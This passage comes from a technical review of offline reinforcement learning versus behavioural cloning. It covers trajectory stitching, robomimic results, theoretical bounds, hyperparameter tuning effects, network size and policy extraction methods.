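The first of Ghugare and colleagues' three abilities probably matters as well. A few trajectories in the diverse data may go from the test start to the test goal, but most go elsewhere, and bootstrapping can learn from the useful part of each. AntMaze therefore tests whether a method can learn from undirected data with a sparse reward, but a high score is weak evidence that the method can connect states that no single trajectory connects.

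Kitchen's mixed data fit the definition better. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) points out that they contain no complete solution to copy, so an agent has to piece together partial runs, and Park and colleagues mark Kitchen as requiring stitching. Yet Kitchen has not favoured value learning. In the comparison by Emmons and colleagues, plain behavioural cloning scored slightly higher on Kitchen than CQL's published results. A policy can earn half the maximum score without stitching by finishing two of the four subtasks in an order seen in the data.

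### Stitching without bootstrapping

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested directly whether a method needs bootstrapping to stitch. They used a grid so that they could know exactly which states an agent had seen. The agent moves one square at a time, picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. There are no walls and every move can be undone, so the task involves little besides stitching. Three boxes can be arranged in 560 ways on a 4 by 4 grid, and eight boxes can be arranged in more than a million ways on a 5 by 5 grid.

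In the *Quarters* test, each training episode starts with all boxes in one quarter of the grid and ends with them in an adjacent quarter. At test time, the agent must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The starts and goals all appear in training, but never in these pairs. This is exact stitching, because the agent can reach the goal by combining two moves it has already learned. In the *Few-to-Many* test, some boxes are already on their targets at the start of each training episode, but none are at test time. This is generalised stitching, because no training episode starts with every box off target, so there is no waypoint at which to join training episodes into a solution.

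The methods included DQN, which bootstraps, and two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive RL and C-learning, which fit values to what happened later in real runs. Each method was trained with five seeds. On Quarters with one box, DQN was near perfect in both training and testing, while the two Monte Carlo methods did far worse in testing than in training, as the standard account predicts. With more boxes, however, DQN's test score fell steadily, reaching zero with four.

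The main cause seems to be the states the agent reached. The sensible plan is to move all the boxes to the adjacent quarter and then move them all to the goal. An agent that moves one box ahead too early leaves boxes in three quarters, an arrangement that never occurred in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test *open* if its solutions tend to leave the training states in this way and *closed* if they can all stay within those states. Bootstrapping passes value between known states but gives no reliable estimate for unknown ones, just as it gives none for untried actions.

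The Few-to-Many setting is closed, and the Monte Carlo methods stitched in it. With three boxes, one of them already in place during training, contrastive RL and C-learning did nearly as well in the test as in training, and DQN performed almost the same in both. A Monte Carlo version of DQN did badly, probably because it explored poorly. Bootstrapping kept an advantage when more boxes were already in place during training, but contrastive RL still did well when it trained on moving three boxes and was tested on moving four.

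Bortkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the value network, which had two hidden layers of 256 units, with one of eight layers of 1,024 units. The larger network improved test scores for both Monte Carlo and bootstrapping methods, by much more than the two kinds of method differed from each other. They conclude that bootstrapping may matter less for stitching as networks grow. Their evidence comes from Few-to-Many, where the two kinds of method already scored similarly, and they did not repeat the experiment on Quarters, where bootstrapping had its clearest lead.

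Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged a network that estimates values, and their result seems to conflict with that of Ghugare and colleagues, who found that extra layers did not help Decision Transformer. But Decision Transformer is a policy that copies actions, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

A network's structure can do some of the joining as well. Myers and colleagues learn a distance between states that obeys the triangle inequality:

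$$d(s,g)\;\le\;d(s,w)+d(w,g)$$

If the trained network puts $w$ at 30 steps from $s$ and $g$ at 50 steps from $w$, it cannot output more than 80 steps from $s$ to $g$, even if no run went all the way. On existing benchmarks, this method does better on stitching tasks than the contrastive methods it builds on. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues tried a similar network in their grid, it lowered the success rate. They suspect this is because every journey in the grid is equally long in both directions, which leaves the network nothing to exploit.

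The grid results apply to D4RL only to a limited extent, because the agents learn online. Each collects 500 million steps with its own policy during training, 500 times as many as a typical D4RL dataset holds. As the policy improves, it produces better runs, and the Monte Carlo values fitted to them improve too, so the agent goes through many rounds of policy improvement without bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo method on a fixed log has only the behaviour policy's runs and improves the policy once. The online agent can also visit a state it overrates and correct the estimate. The results therefore suggest that generalisation in a large network can partly replace bootstrapping, but they give much less evidence on whether one round of improvement on a fixed log can replace many.

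## Robomimic, and when cloning is enough

Robomimic's human demonstrations already complete the task, so they leave little to stitch. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), a paper on online fine-tuning, reports 300 successful demonstrations per task in the multi-human sets. Because the reward is binary, these demonstrations all have the same return. Filtering by return would keep all of them, and a return-conditioned policy would amount to plain behavior cloning.

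Values can still differ between demonstrations, because the discount makes a slow success worth less than a fast one. At a discount of 0.99, the first state of an average Can demonstration has a value of about 0.24 for the good pair of operators (143 steps) and 0.05 for the inexperienced pair (304 steps). A method that learns values could in principle use this difference to favour the better operators.

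### Six methods on three kinds of data

Mandlekar and colleagues compared three kinds of cloning with three methods that learn values. Plain BC takes only the current state as input. BC-RNN adds memory through a recurrent network that resets every ten steps. HBC (hierarchical behavioural cloning) uses one network to propose a state to reach a short way ahead and another to produce the actions to get there. The value-learning methods are BCQ, CQL and IRIS. IRIS extends HBC by drawing several candidate target states and picking the one that a value function trained with BCQ rates highest.

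The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that receive the objects' exact positions. The gap is the best value-learning score minus the best cloning score.

| Dataset | BC | BC-RNN | HBC | BCQ | CQL | IRIS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-generated | 65.3 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 91.3 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 25.3 |
| Can, machine-generated | 64.7 | 68.7 | 40.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 48.0 | 6.6 |
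| Lift, proficient-human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Can, proficient-human | 95.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Square, proficient-human | 78.7 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 78.7 | −5.3 |
| Transport, proficient-human | 17.3 | 71.3 | 48.6 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 | −30.0 |
| Tool Hang, proficient-human | 29.3 | 19.3 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | −18.7 |
| Lift, multi-human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
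| Can, multi-human | 86.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 92.7 | −7.3 |
| Square, multi-human | 52.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 | 52.7 | −25.3 |
| Transport, multi-human | 11.3 | 65.3 | 14.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 10.7 | −54.6 |

No value-learning method beats the best cloning method on any of the nine human datasets. They tie on three, all at 100%, and cloning scores higher on the other six, by more than 50 points on Transport. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, cloning and value learning often score about the same.

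The order partly reverses on the machine-generated data, where BCQ beats cloning on both tasks and IRIS beats it only on Lift, while CQL scores below plain cloning on both. But when the policies received camera images instead of object positions, BCQ's lead over BC-RNN shrank to 7.4 points on Lift and 2.0 on Can, both within the spread between seeds. The six methods also omit an obvious baseline, cloning only the successful runs, which matters because most of the saved policies that generated these data never succeeded.

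On Square, adding 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair of operators to 100 from the good pair raised BC-RNN's score from 66.0 to 73.3. The same addition cut plain cloning's score from 58.7 to 46.7. It also cut the score of BCQ, an offline RL method, from 32.0 to 15.3, although mixed-skill data should suit offline RL, which is partly meant to make use of uneven data.

The diagnostic Can-Paired set, which has one success and one deliberate failure from each starting position, gives even stronger evidence against BCQ and CQL. IRIS scored 75.3, BC-RNN 70.0, BCQ 44.7 and CQL 6.0. Keeping only the successes would leave 100 good demonstrations, enough for BC-RNN to be nearly perfect on Can. The rewards therefore contain the information a learner needs, but BCQ and CQL fail to extract it.

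### Where the value functions go wrong

Part of the explanation is that people act on more than the current state. Memory adds 54 points to cloning on both Transport sets and 25 on multi-human Square. It adds only 4 or 5 on the machine-generated sets, whose source policies had no memory either. (Tool Hang is an exception. With object positions BC-RNN scores below plain cloning there, but with images it scores 67.3 against 20.0.)

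Neither BCQ nor plain BC has memory, so memory can't explain why BCQ does worse. To find the cause, Mandlekar and colleagues gave BCQ's action sampler the same settings as BC. The two then differed at test time only in how they chose among sampled actions, BC at random and BCQ by the highest Q-value. Choosing by the learned Q-function did worse than choosing at random, scoring 32.0 against 95.3 on proficient-human Can and 4.0 against 52.7 on multi-human Square.

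IRIS and HBC are a second controlled comparison because they differ only in the value function that IRIS uses to select target states. Adding it doubled the score on machine-generated Lift. On the human datasets, it lowered five scores by 3 to 19 points, left three at 100, and raised one by 1.4 points.

One possible reason is that the reward arrives only at the end. In an average multi-human Transport run, it has to propagate back through 653 steps to reach the value estimate for the start, and at a discount of 0.99 only about 0.14% of it remains. But the machine-generated data have the same binary reward, so sparsity alone cannot explain the reversal. The machine data also include failures, which provide examples of unsuccessful actions. Can-Paired has failures too, though, and the value methods still did poorly there.

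Dataset size may also matter. Proficient-human Square has about 30,000 rows, compared with 585,000 for machine-generated Can and a million for a typical D4RL log. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Mandlekar and colleagues varied the amount of data only for BC-RNN. With a fifth of the demonstrations, it still succeeded 75 to 100% of the time on Lift and Can but did much worse on Square and Transport.

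Choosing a final policy is also difficult because success rates vary widely between checkpoints. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out data, as is usual in supervised learning, fails badly here. With 30% of the data held out, the best BC-RNN checkpoint on proficient-human Square succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the one with the lowest held-out error succeeded 2.7% of the time. The held-out error was lowest early in training, but the success rate kept rising long afterwards.

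The table above avoids this problem by reporting the best of 40 checkpoints, each tested for 50 episodes in the simulator. This inflates every method's score. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at every checkpoint and the tests were independent, the best of the 40 would score about 65%. The scores are therefore unrealistic for offline use, but choosing checkpoints this way doesn't explain why cloning comes out ahead.

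### When offline RL should beat cloning

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked what kinds of tasks and data allow value learning to outperform behavioral cloning. They assume that the states fit in a small table and that the total reward is at most 1 per run, as in tasks that end in success or failure. The *horizon* $H$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps at a discount of 0.99.

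Their measure of data quality is $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that pair. It equals 1 if the data come from the best policy and grows as they miss parts of its path. With $|S|$ states and $N$ rows, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most

$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{pessimistic RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

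With 100 states, a million rows and a horizon of 100, the bound for perfect data is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for RL. If $C^*$ rises to 1.01, cloning's bound rises to 0.51, while RL's stays at 0.11. A hundred times more data would lower RL's bound to about 0.01 but leave cloning's at 0.50, because the first term of cloning's bound does not contain $N$. Cloning copies the flaws in its data even when there is more of it, whereas RL can use rewards to give those flaws less weight.

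With a perfect expert, no method can do better than about $|S|H/N$ in the worst case. All the loss then comes from states that the log does not contain, and rewards don't help there. Value learning needs some further advantage, and Kumar and colleagues identify three:

- *Different starting positions.* If the robot starts in places where the expert seldom started, the data no longer match the best policy's path, even if every logged action was right.
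- *Few critical states.* In a wide tunnel almost any forward direction will do, and only at a narrow doorway does the exact action matter. Rewards can show which actions are good enough in the tunnel, while a clone tries to copy one of them precisely. The proof lets any policy spend at most a fraction $1/H$ of its time in critical states, and also requires good coverage of every state.
- *Noisy experts.* If the data also cover the surroundings of the best path, RL's shortfall grows with $\sqrt H$, compared with $H$ for a clone of an equal amount of perfect data. Going from a horizon of 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 100.

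They also show that many rounds of policy improvement outperform a single round when the behaviour policy rarely takes the good actions, and that the gap grows with the horizon.

Their main experiments test CQL on image-based robot-arm tasks (not robomimic's), AntMaze, Adroit and Atari games. The robot-arm data came from a scripted controller or a noisy version of it. "Tuned" CQL had its regularisation adjusted without using the simulator, while cloning was scored at its best checkpoint.

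| Task | BC, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| open-grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

With expert data, untuned CQL beat cloning only on close-open-grasp, by 2.6 points, which is within the noise. Tuned CQL beat cloning on all three tasks. The noisy data made a much larger difference, which is the strongest result in the paper, but the comparison changes both the method and the data and doesn't include cloning on the noisy data. On Adroit's human demonstrations, neither method was clearly better. Tuned CQL scored 78.1 against 71.0 on hammer, 79.1 against 86.3 on door and 74.1 against 73.0 on pen, and both methods failed on relocate. On seven Atari games with noisy expert data, CQL clearly beat the one-step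 method, as the theory predicts.

### Robomimic against these conditions

Robomimic's rewards fit the theory, and its tasks run from about 50 steps to over 650. Long horizons should favour RL if the data have the right kind of noise, but BCQ and CQL do worst on the longest tasks.

Critical states are a likely obstacle. Kumar and colleagues give grasping as an example of a task with few of them, because an arm far from the object can move in many ways and still pick it up. But at a horizon of 100, their condition allows 1% of the time in critical states, which is one or two steps of a typical Square demonstration. Gripping a nut and lowering it over a rod almost certainly takes longer. Nobody seems to have measured this on robomimic, so this is a guess based on what the task involves.

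The human data are noisy in the sense that the weaker operators miss grasps and try again. But they always recover, and their mistakes may not cover the area around a good path nearly as well as a deliberately noisy controller does. On Square, with only the inexperienced pair's data, BCQ scored 5.3 and plain cloning scored 22.0. The machine-generated datasets are much closer to the noisy data in the theory, and BCQ does lead on them. This result agrees with Kumar and colleagues.

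The theory's bound for cloning also does not apply to BC-RNN, the method that performs best, because the bound covers only policies without memory. Much of the difference between methods on robomimic comes from how well they represent human behaviour, which a tabular analysis leaves out.

### Better clones: chunks and diffusion

Since 2021, cloning has improved mainly in this respect. *Action chunking* trains the policy to predict a short sequence of actions, which the robot carries out before querying the policy again. Suppose an operator always waits four steps before closing the gripper, and nothing in the scene changes meanwhile. The log contains four "wait" actions and one "close" action for the same scene. A memoryless clone therefore closes the gripper with probability one in five at each step, and may wait far longer than the operator ever did. A chunk of five actions can contain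 the whole pattern. ACT, which performed best on human data in the comparison by Omi and colleagues, uses action chunking.

A *diffusion policy* also predicts action sequences, and is better at representing several ways of doing the same thing. Training adds random noise to logged action sequences and teaches a network to remove it. At test time, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to produce a plausible sequence. If half the operators reach for the nut from the left and half from the right, a clone trained on squared error predicts a reach between the two, while a diffusion policy generates one or the other.

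In an experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues, predicting a mixture of actions mattered more when the data came from many people. Their BC-RNN outputs a mixture of five possible actions. When they replaced this with a single prediction, the score fell by 2 points on the one-operator sets for Square and Transport. On the multi-human sets, it fell from 78.0 to 58.0 for Square and from 65.3 to 27.3 for Transport.

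Recent papers mostly use robomimic to test cloning policies. *L1 Sample Flow for Efficient Visuomotor Learning* (2025) uses the Square, Transport and Tool Hang tasks to test policies built on the diffusion policy's network, and *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) calls the suite a benchmark for imitation learning. On D4RL, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a broad overview of the field, reports that cloning with a diffusion policy, or a faster relative of it, performs about as well as many popular offline RL methods.

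Even for cloned policies, Robomimic scores partly measure speed. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) retrained BC-RNN on Square and Can with demonstrations from the good pair of operators, the inexperienced pair, or both. Robomimic stops a multi-human test after 25 seconds, and the inexperienced operators are slow. With 100 of their demonstrations on Square, policies succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. With 100 demonstrations from the good pair, the rates were 55% and 57%. Most of the apparent difference in quality on Square therefore came from slower policies running out of time. On Can, the longer limit removed only about a quarter of the difference.

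These rates come from the last checkpoint of each run. Mandlekar and colleagues reported 66.0 on the good pair's Square data using the best checkpoint, and the choice of checkpoint probably accounts for much of the 11-point difference.

Guo and colleagues also found that mixing operators itself makes demonstrations less useful. On Square, a half-and-half set needed 13% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predict, at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the mixed set did worse than the inexperienced pair's data alone, 47% against 52%. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that extra demonstrations from weak operators help BC-RNN, because there the total doubled. A good value function might be able to pick one consistent way of acting out of several, so value learning could still help here.

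### Value learning on chunks

Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, bring the same idea to the Q-function. Their method, Q-chunking, clones the data with a flow policy, a close relative of the diffusion policy that outputs five actions at a time. It draws several chunks from the clone, and a Q-function that rates whole chunks picks the best:

$$Q(s_t,a_{t:t+h})\;\leftarrow\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^h\,Q(s_{t+h},a^{*}_{t+h:t+2h})$$

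Here $h$ is the chunk length and $a^{*}$ is the best-rated chunk at the state $h$ steps later. With five-action chunks, value propagates across an average multi-human Transport run in about 131 updates instead of 653. Ordinary multi-step backups also reduce the number of updates, but they credit the first action with rewards that depended on the later logged actions, which the new policy might not take. A chunked Q-function has all five actions as input, so it credits the rewards to the full sequence that produced them.

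This addresses two suspected causes of failure on human data, the dependence on history and the many steps over which value must propagate back from the reward. The tests on three robomimic tasks with multi-human data begin with a million training steps on the logged data alone. Across robomimic and OGBench, the paper describes its offline results as competitive with earlier methods and sometimes better. However, all the methods it compares learn values. Without a plain behavior-cloned version of the same flow policy, the comparison cannot show whether the Q-function adds anything to cloning.

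Value learning has not yet been shown to beat a good behavioral cloning policy on robomimic's ordinary human datasets when both train only on offline data. Its best result on human data is IRIS's lead of about 5 points on Can-Paired, a dataset designed to reward value learning, and cloning only the successful demonstrations would probably do better there. Learning values over action chunks might change this. Scoring the same chunked policy with and without the Q-function, before any online training, would settle the question.

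### With online practice

Most recent reinforcement learning work on robomimic starts from a cloned policy and then lets the robot practise in the simulator. This is a different problem from offline learning, because practice supplies the failures and corrections that the human logs lack. In Li, Zhou and Levine's robomimic experiments, the Q-chunking methods consistently beat their single-action counterparts over training that included a million online steps. Their OGBench averages suggest that the benefit arises mostly online. After offline training, the chunked method succeeded on 52% of attempts and its single-action version on 51%. After the online steps, they succeeded on 86% and 63%.

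*Drifting Field Policy* (Koo, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise pretrains a policy by cloning, then uses a Q-function during online training to choose which of the policy's own actions it should imitate. It came first on 9 of 12 robomimic and OGBench tasks and second on the other three. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) starts from diffusion policies cloned on the multi-human data and changes how the cloning is done so that later fine-tuning works better.

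## Tuning, network size and policy extraction

On robomimic, a method's score depended heavily on how well its policy network represented human behaviour, whether or not it learned values. Similar factors affect comparisons on D4RL and its successors, where hyperparameters, network size and the step that turns values into actions can each hide a benefit of value learning or create the appearance of one.

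### Settings chosen in the simulator

Suppose a value-learning method scores 90 with one in ten settings and 10 with the rest, while behavior cloning scores 50 with any setting. A researcher who tries 50 random settings in the simulator and reports the best will almost certainly report 90 for value learning and 50 for cloning. With only five tries, the chance of finding a good setting is 41%, so the researcher will more often report 10 for value learning. A user who has only the logged data and picks a setting at random will score 18 on average.

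The result from 50 tries accurately shows what the method can do, but an offline user cannot reproduce it because they have nowhere to run the 50 policies. Researchers still commonly tune offline methods this way. Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose each dataset's penalty by running the policies in the simulator, as did most later studies that tuned each dataset separately. The practice tends to favour methods with many influential settings. In Omi and colleagues' searches, plain cloning has six settings to tune and BCQ has eleven.

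Reporting the best evaluation during training has the same flaw. Kang and colleagues note that it overstates performance and is impossible in realistic offline use, so they average the last several evaluations instead. For TD3+BC, the total over nine D4RL locomotion datasets is 737.8 by the best evaluation and 597.7 by the average at the end. The one-step method's total at the end is 675.6, which is between these two figures, so a paper that mixed the two rules could put either method ahead.

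One way to choose settings from the logged data alone is fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new Q-function for each finished policy and ranks the policies by their estimated returns. Omi and colleagues cite a study in which Paine and colleagues trained 2,560 policies and found that this method often ranked them correctly. Because fitted Q evaluation is a form of off-policy evaluation, it is least reliable for policies whose actions differ most from those in the data.

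### Ten methods on 114 datasets

To see how much tuning matters, Omi and colleagues spent nearly a million GPU-hours training 162,864 policies. They tried up to 200 settings for each method on each dataset, ran each final policy for 100 episodes, and released the results as JumpStart. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the average return of the dataset's trajectories gets 1.

Most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but on continuous control the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. Tuning also changed which method scored higher. On 49 datasets, BCQ was ahead of IQL with the original code and settings recommended by each method's developers, but IQL was ahead after the full search.

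Offline RL papers usually report how much scores vary between seeds, but in 92% of 731 method–dataset pairs, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings. The two spreads were about equal only among the best quarter of settings. A gap between two methods' scores can therefore come from tuning even when it is several times larger than the spread between seeds.

Omi and colleagues also built default settings that need no search on the new task. For each method, they took the median of the settings that had worked best on other environments. On 25 held-out environments, the software library's defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and the fully tuned versions 0.93. About a quarter of the fully tuned score therefore depends on having a simulator. These figures pool six methods, so they don't show whether value learning loses more than cloning does when neither is tuned.

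The scores are *interquartile means*, which drop the highest and lowest quarter of the results and average the rest. ACT, the cloning method that predicts short sequences of actions, came first overall on continuous control, but the leader differed by group:

| Group (datasets) | BC | Filtered BC | BCQ | IQL | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (6) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Adroit (12) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
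| Kitchen (3) | 1.74 | 1.69 | 0.16 | 1.53 | 2.13 |
| PointMaze (8) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Decision Transformer led on Adroit with 0.75. BCQ's lead on PointMaze was small compared with its 95% interval of ±0.26. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, IQL had the highest interquartile mean, but seven of the other nine methods scored between 1.017 and 1.035, with intervals of ±0.026 to ±0.047. The Minari baselines, which use some of the same data, also show ties.

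On AntMaze, conclusions about value learning depend heavily on which cloning method is the baseline. On the large maze with "diverse" data, ReBRAC was the best value-learning method at 0.46 and plain cloning scored 0.00, so value learning seems to account for the entire score if plain cloning is the only baseline. But Decision Transformer, which learns no values, scored 0.45 on the same data, and ACT scored 0.80. The comparison with ACT favors ACT, because it predicts several actions at once and the value-learning methods predict one.

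IQL's results also give little evidence of how many rounds of improvement it needed. The search covered expectiles from 0.5, where IQL is a one-step method, to 0.9, so a setting that did well on some dataset may have been close to one-step. The study has no separate one-step method for comparison.

The choice of datasets also matters. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes and counted how often a method other than the overall winner came first.

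| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

They searched these draws and found subsets of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ clearly ranked first. The original Decision Transformer paper evaluated continuous control on 12 datasets.

### A target set by the data

The JumpStart scale calls the dataset's average return "expert" performance, whatever the quality of the data. This affects the study's second summary measure, the *optimality gap*, which averages the shortfall from 1 over the datasets:

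$$\text{optimality gap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(1-x_i,\,0)$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on dataset $i$. A perfect copy of the behaviour policy scores about 1 everywhere and has a gap of zero. A method that improves on the data also has a gap of zero, so an improvement on one dataset can't offset a collapse on another. This favours cloning, which seldom does much better or much worse than its data, over value learning, which can do either.

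In the inverted pendulum task, a cart has to keep a pole upright. On the medium data, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC all scored 11.13 with no variation, which suggests that they balanced the pole until time ran out. Plain cloning scored 1.59 and ACT 1.50. Value learning scored about seven times as high as cloning, yet the optimality gap is zero for all five methods because it ignores differences above 1. The interquartile mean counts scores above 1, but it drops the top quarter, where these scores fall.

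The same rule would erase one of D4RL's clearest differences. The data in hopper-medium average 44.3 on D4RL's scale, while cloning scores about 53.5 and ReBRAC 102.3. On the JumpStart scale, cloning would score 1.2 and ReBRAC 2.3, and both gaps would be zero.

The scale cannot fully explain ACT's lead, because ACT also comes first on the interquartile mean, and in AntMaze it leads on scores below 1. The data also suit cloning. Each of the 28 MuJoCo datasets comes from a single trained policy, so there is no mixture of good and bad runs to sort out. For each Atari game, the data are 100,000 steps from one expert. Filtered cloning scores 0.986 there, plain cloning 0.953, CQL 0.911 and BCQ 0.052, with intervals of about ±0.1 for the first three. IQL and ReBRAC were not run on Atari. In theory, value learning has the least to add when the data are good and come from one source.

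### Implementation choices

Details that papers treat as minor can matter as much as the method. Kang and colleagues tested 20 such details, including network initialisation, reward rescaling and learning rate, in three value-learning methods on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets.

The largest effect was on CRR, a form of value-weighted cloning. Its total rose from 525.2, far below IQL's 692.4, to 702.3, slightly above it. This gain of about 20 points per dataset came mainly from LayerNorm and a second Q-network. CQL rose from 698.5 to 731.9. IQL was already at its best, but each of five single changes lowered its score by more than 14%. Leaving the rewards unscaled lowered it by 17.2%.

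Kang and colleagues then ran the improved versions and several other methods under the same protocol. The table's first column is the total over the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, and the second is the total over the six AntMaze datasets. The third covers six tasks from RL Unplugged, a suite whose logs contain the whole learning history of an online agent.

| Method | D4RL locomotion | D4RL AntMaze | RL Unplugged |
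|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 469.6 | 98.5 | 1730.4 |
| Filtered cloning, top 10% | 627.9 | 128.5 | 2036.8 |
| One-step | 675.6 | 115.2 | 2038.4 |
| TD3+BC | 597.7 | 98.4 | 2425.7 |
| IQL | 690.2 | 384.0 | 3076.9 |
| CRR, improved | 703.9 | 41.9 | 3000.3 |
| CQL, improved | 717.9 | 89.0 | 2076.6 |

On locomotion, the best iterative method leads the one-step method by 42 points. Implementation changes to CRR raised its score by 177 points, about four times as much. Locomotion scores are therefore weak evidence about iteration unless the implementations match closely.

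The other two columns show that choices that work well for locomotion may not carry over to other tasks. The improved CQL is first on locomotion but barely ahead of filtered cloning on RL Unplugged, and the improved CRR scores zero on five of the six mazes. IQL's advantage in the mazes is too large for the usual details to explain, though the CQL figure there is doubtful. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's published total of 303.6 even after a careful search, and Emmons and colleagues had the same trouble.

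### The size of the policy network

A larger network can make a seemingly broken method work well. In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) built a testbed called MOOD to study learning from logs that contain behaviour meant for other tasks. They trained simulated robots to stand, walk, run or explore, merged the logs, and relabelled every row with the reward for one target task.

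The merged log contains everything in the target task's own log, so a good method should do at least as well with it as with that log alone. With the usual small networks (two hidden layers of 256 units), the value-learning methods did worse. On the humanoid robot, AWAC, the actor-critic method with weighted cloning, fell from a score of 70.6 to 18.2. The table gives total scores over four robots, and a score of 100 on one robot matches the best run in the data.

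| Method | Target task's data, small networks | Merged data, small networks | Merged data, large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 360.3 | 284.8 | 373.0 |
| AWAC | 355.5 | 276.4 | 355.9 |
| TD3+BC | 326.7 | 276.2 | 370.2 |

The large policy network has five hidden layers of 1,024 units, while the Q-networks grew only from two layers to three. IQL's values don't depend on its policy, so nearly all of its 88-point gain must come from the larger policy network extracting a better policy from a similar value function.

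A separate test on AWAC, with an ensemble of five Q-networks, confirms this. Enlarging only the Q-networks gave a total of 299.0, enlarging only the policy gave 367.3, and enlarging both gave 364.1. With the small policy and enlarged Q-networks, sampling 50 actions at each step and taking the one with the highest Q-value raised the total from 299.0 to 333.9, so the Q-function already contained information that the small policy could not represent.

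Cetin and colleagues suspect that a small policy network loses its ability to learn as training goes on, because the actions it should imitate keep changing as the value estimates change. Resetting the policy's weights every 300,000 steps helped the small network but not the large one, which fits this explanation.

Larger networks also improve scores on D4RL. With these networks and per-task tuning, IQL, AWAC and TD3+BC each total between 807 and 816 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 677.4 for the original TD3+BC. IQL reaches 463.1 on AntMaze. On datasets that mix 90% random trajectories with 10% better ones, the large IQL scored 500.5 in total, compared with 478.1 for IQL with an earlier method that samples good trajectories more often during training.

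This is good evidence that small networks limit how well value learning performs, but weaker evidence that value learning is necessary, because the main comparisons leave out plain or filtered behavior cloning with the same large policy. ACT's results on AntMaze suggest that a better network could also considerably improve behavior cloning's scores.

### Turning values into actions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied policy extraction directly in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They considered only methods in which the policy does not affect value learning, so that they could train one value function and compare three ways of extracting a policy from it.

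*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) is the exponentially weighted cloning described earlier. *DDPG+BC* is a close relative of TD3+BC's actor. It follows the slope of the Q-function towards better actions and adds a cloning term:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,\bar a_{\pi}(s))+\eta\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\bar a_\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\eta$ sets the strength of the cloning. The third way is the simplest one-step operator of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which samples several actions from a behavior-cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value.

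A small example shows how AWR and DDPG+BC differ. Suppose the dataset contains the actions 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for some state, and the Q-function is $Q(a)=a$. AWR with $\beta=10$ weights these actions in the ratio 1 to 7.4 to 54.6, so a policy that outputs a single Gaussian centres it at 0.37. The centre never passes 0.4, however large $\beta$ is. For DDPG+BC with a squared-distance cloning term, the best action is $0.2+1/(2\eta)$, which is 0.3 for $\eta=5$ and 0.7 for $\eta=1$. The action 0.7 is larger than any in the dataset. If the Q-function is accurate at 0.7, DDPG+BC finds a better action that AWR cannot reach, but otherwise it suffers from the extrapolation error that offline methods try to avoid.

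AWR also uses data inefficiently. In the example, the best action gets 87% of the weight, so the policy learns from the equivalent of 1.3 rows out of three. On a small dataset, Park and colleagues found that AWR with a high $\beta$ overfitted badly. When no state appears twice in a log, as is normal for robot data, each state has only one logged action, which gets a positive weight however bad it is. A flexible enough network can fit all of these actions, which reduces AWR to plain cloning.

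Park and colleagues separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, and scored every combination. If the score rises mainly with more data for one of them, that component is limiting performance. In the goal-reaching AntMaze task, AWR was limited by the policy at every $\beta$. DDPG+BC was limited by the policy when $\eta$ was large and by the value function when $\eta$ was small, and an intermediate $\eta$ did well even with only 100,000 steps of data.

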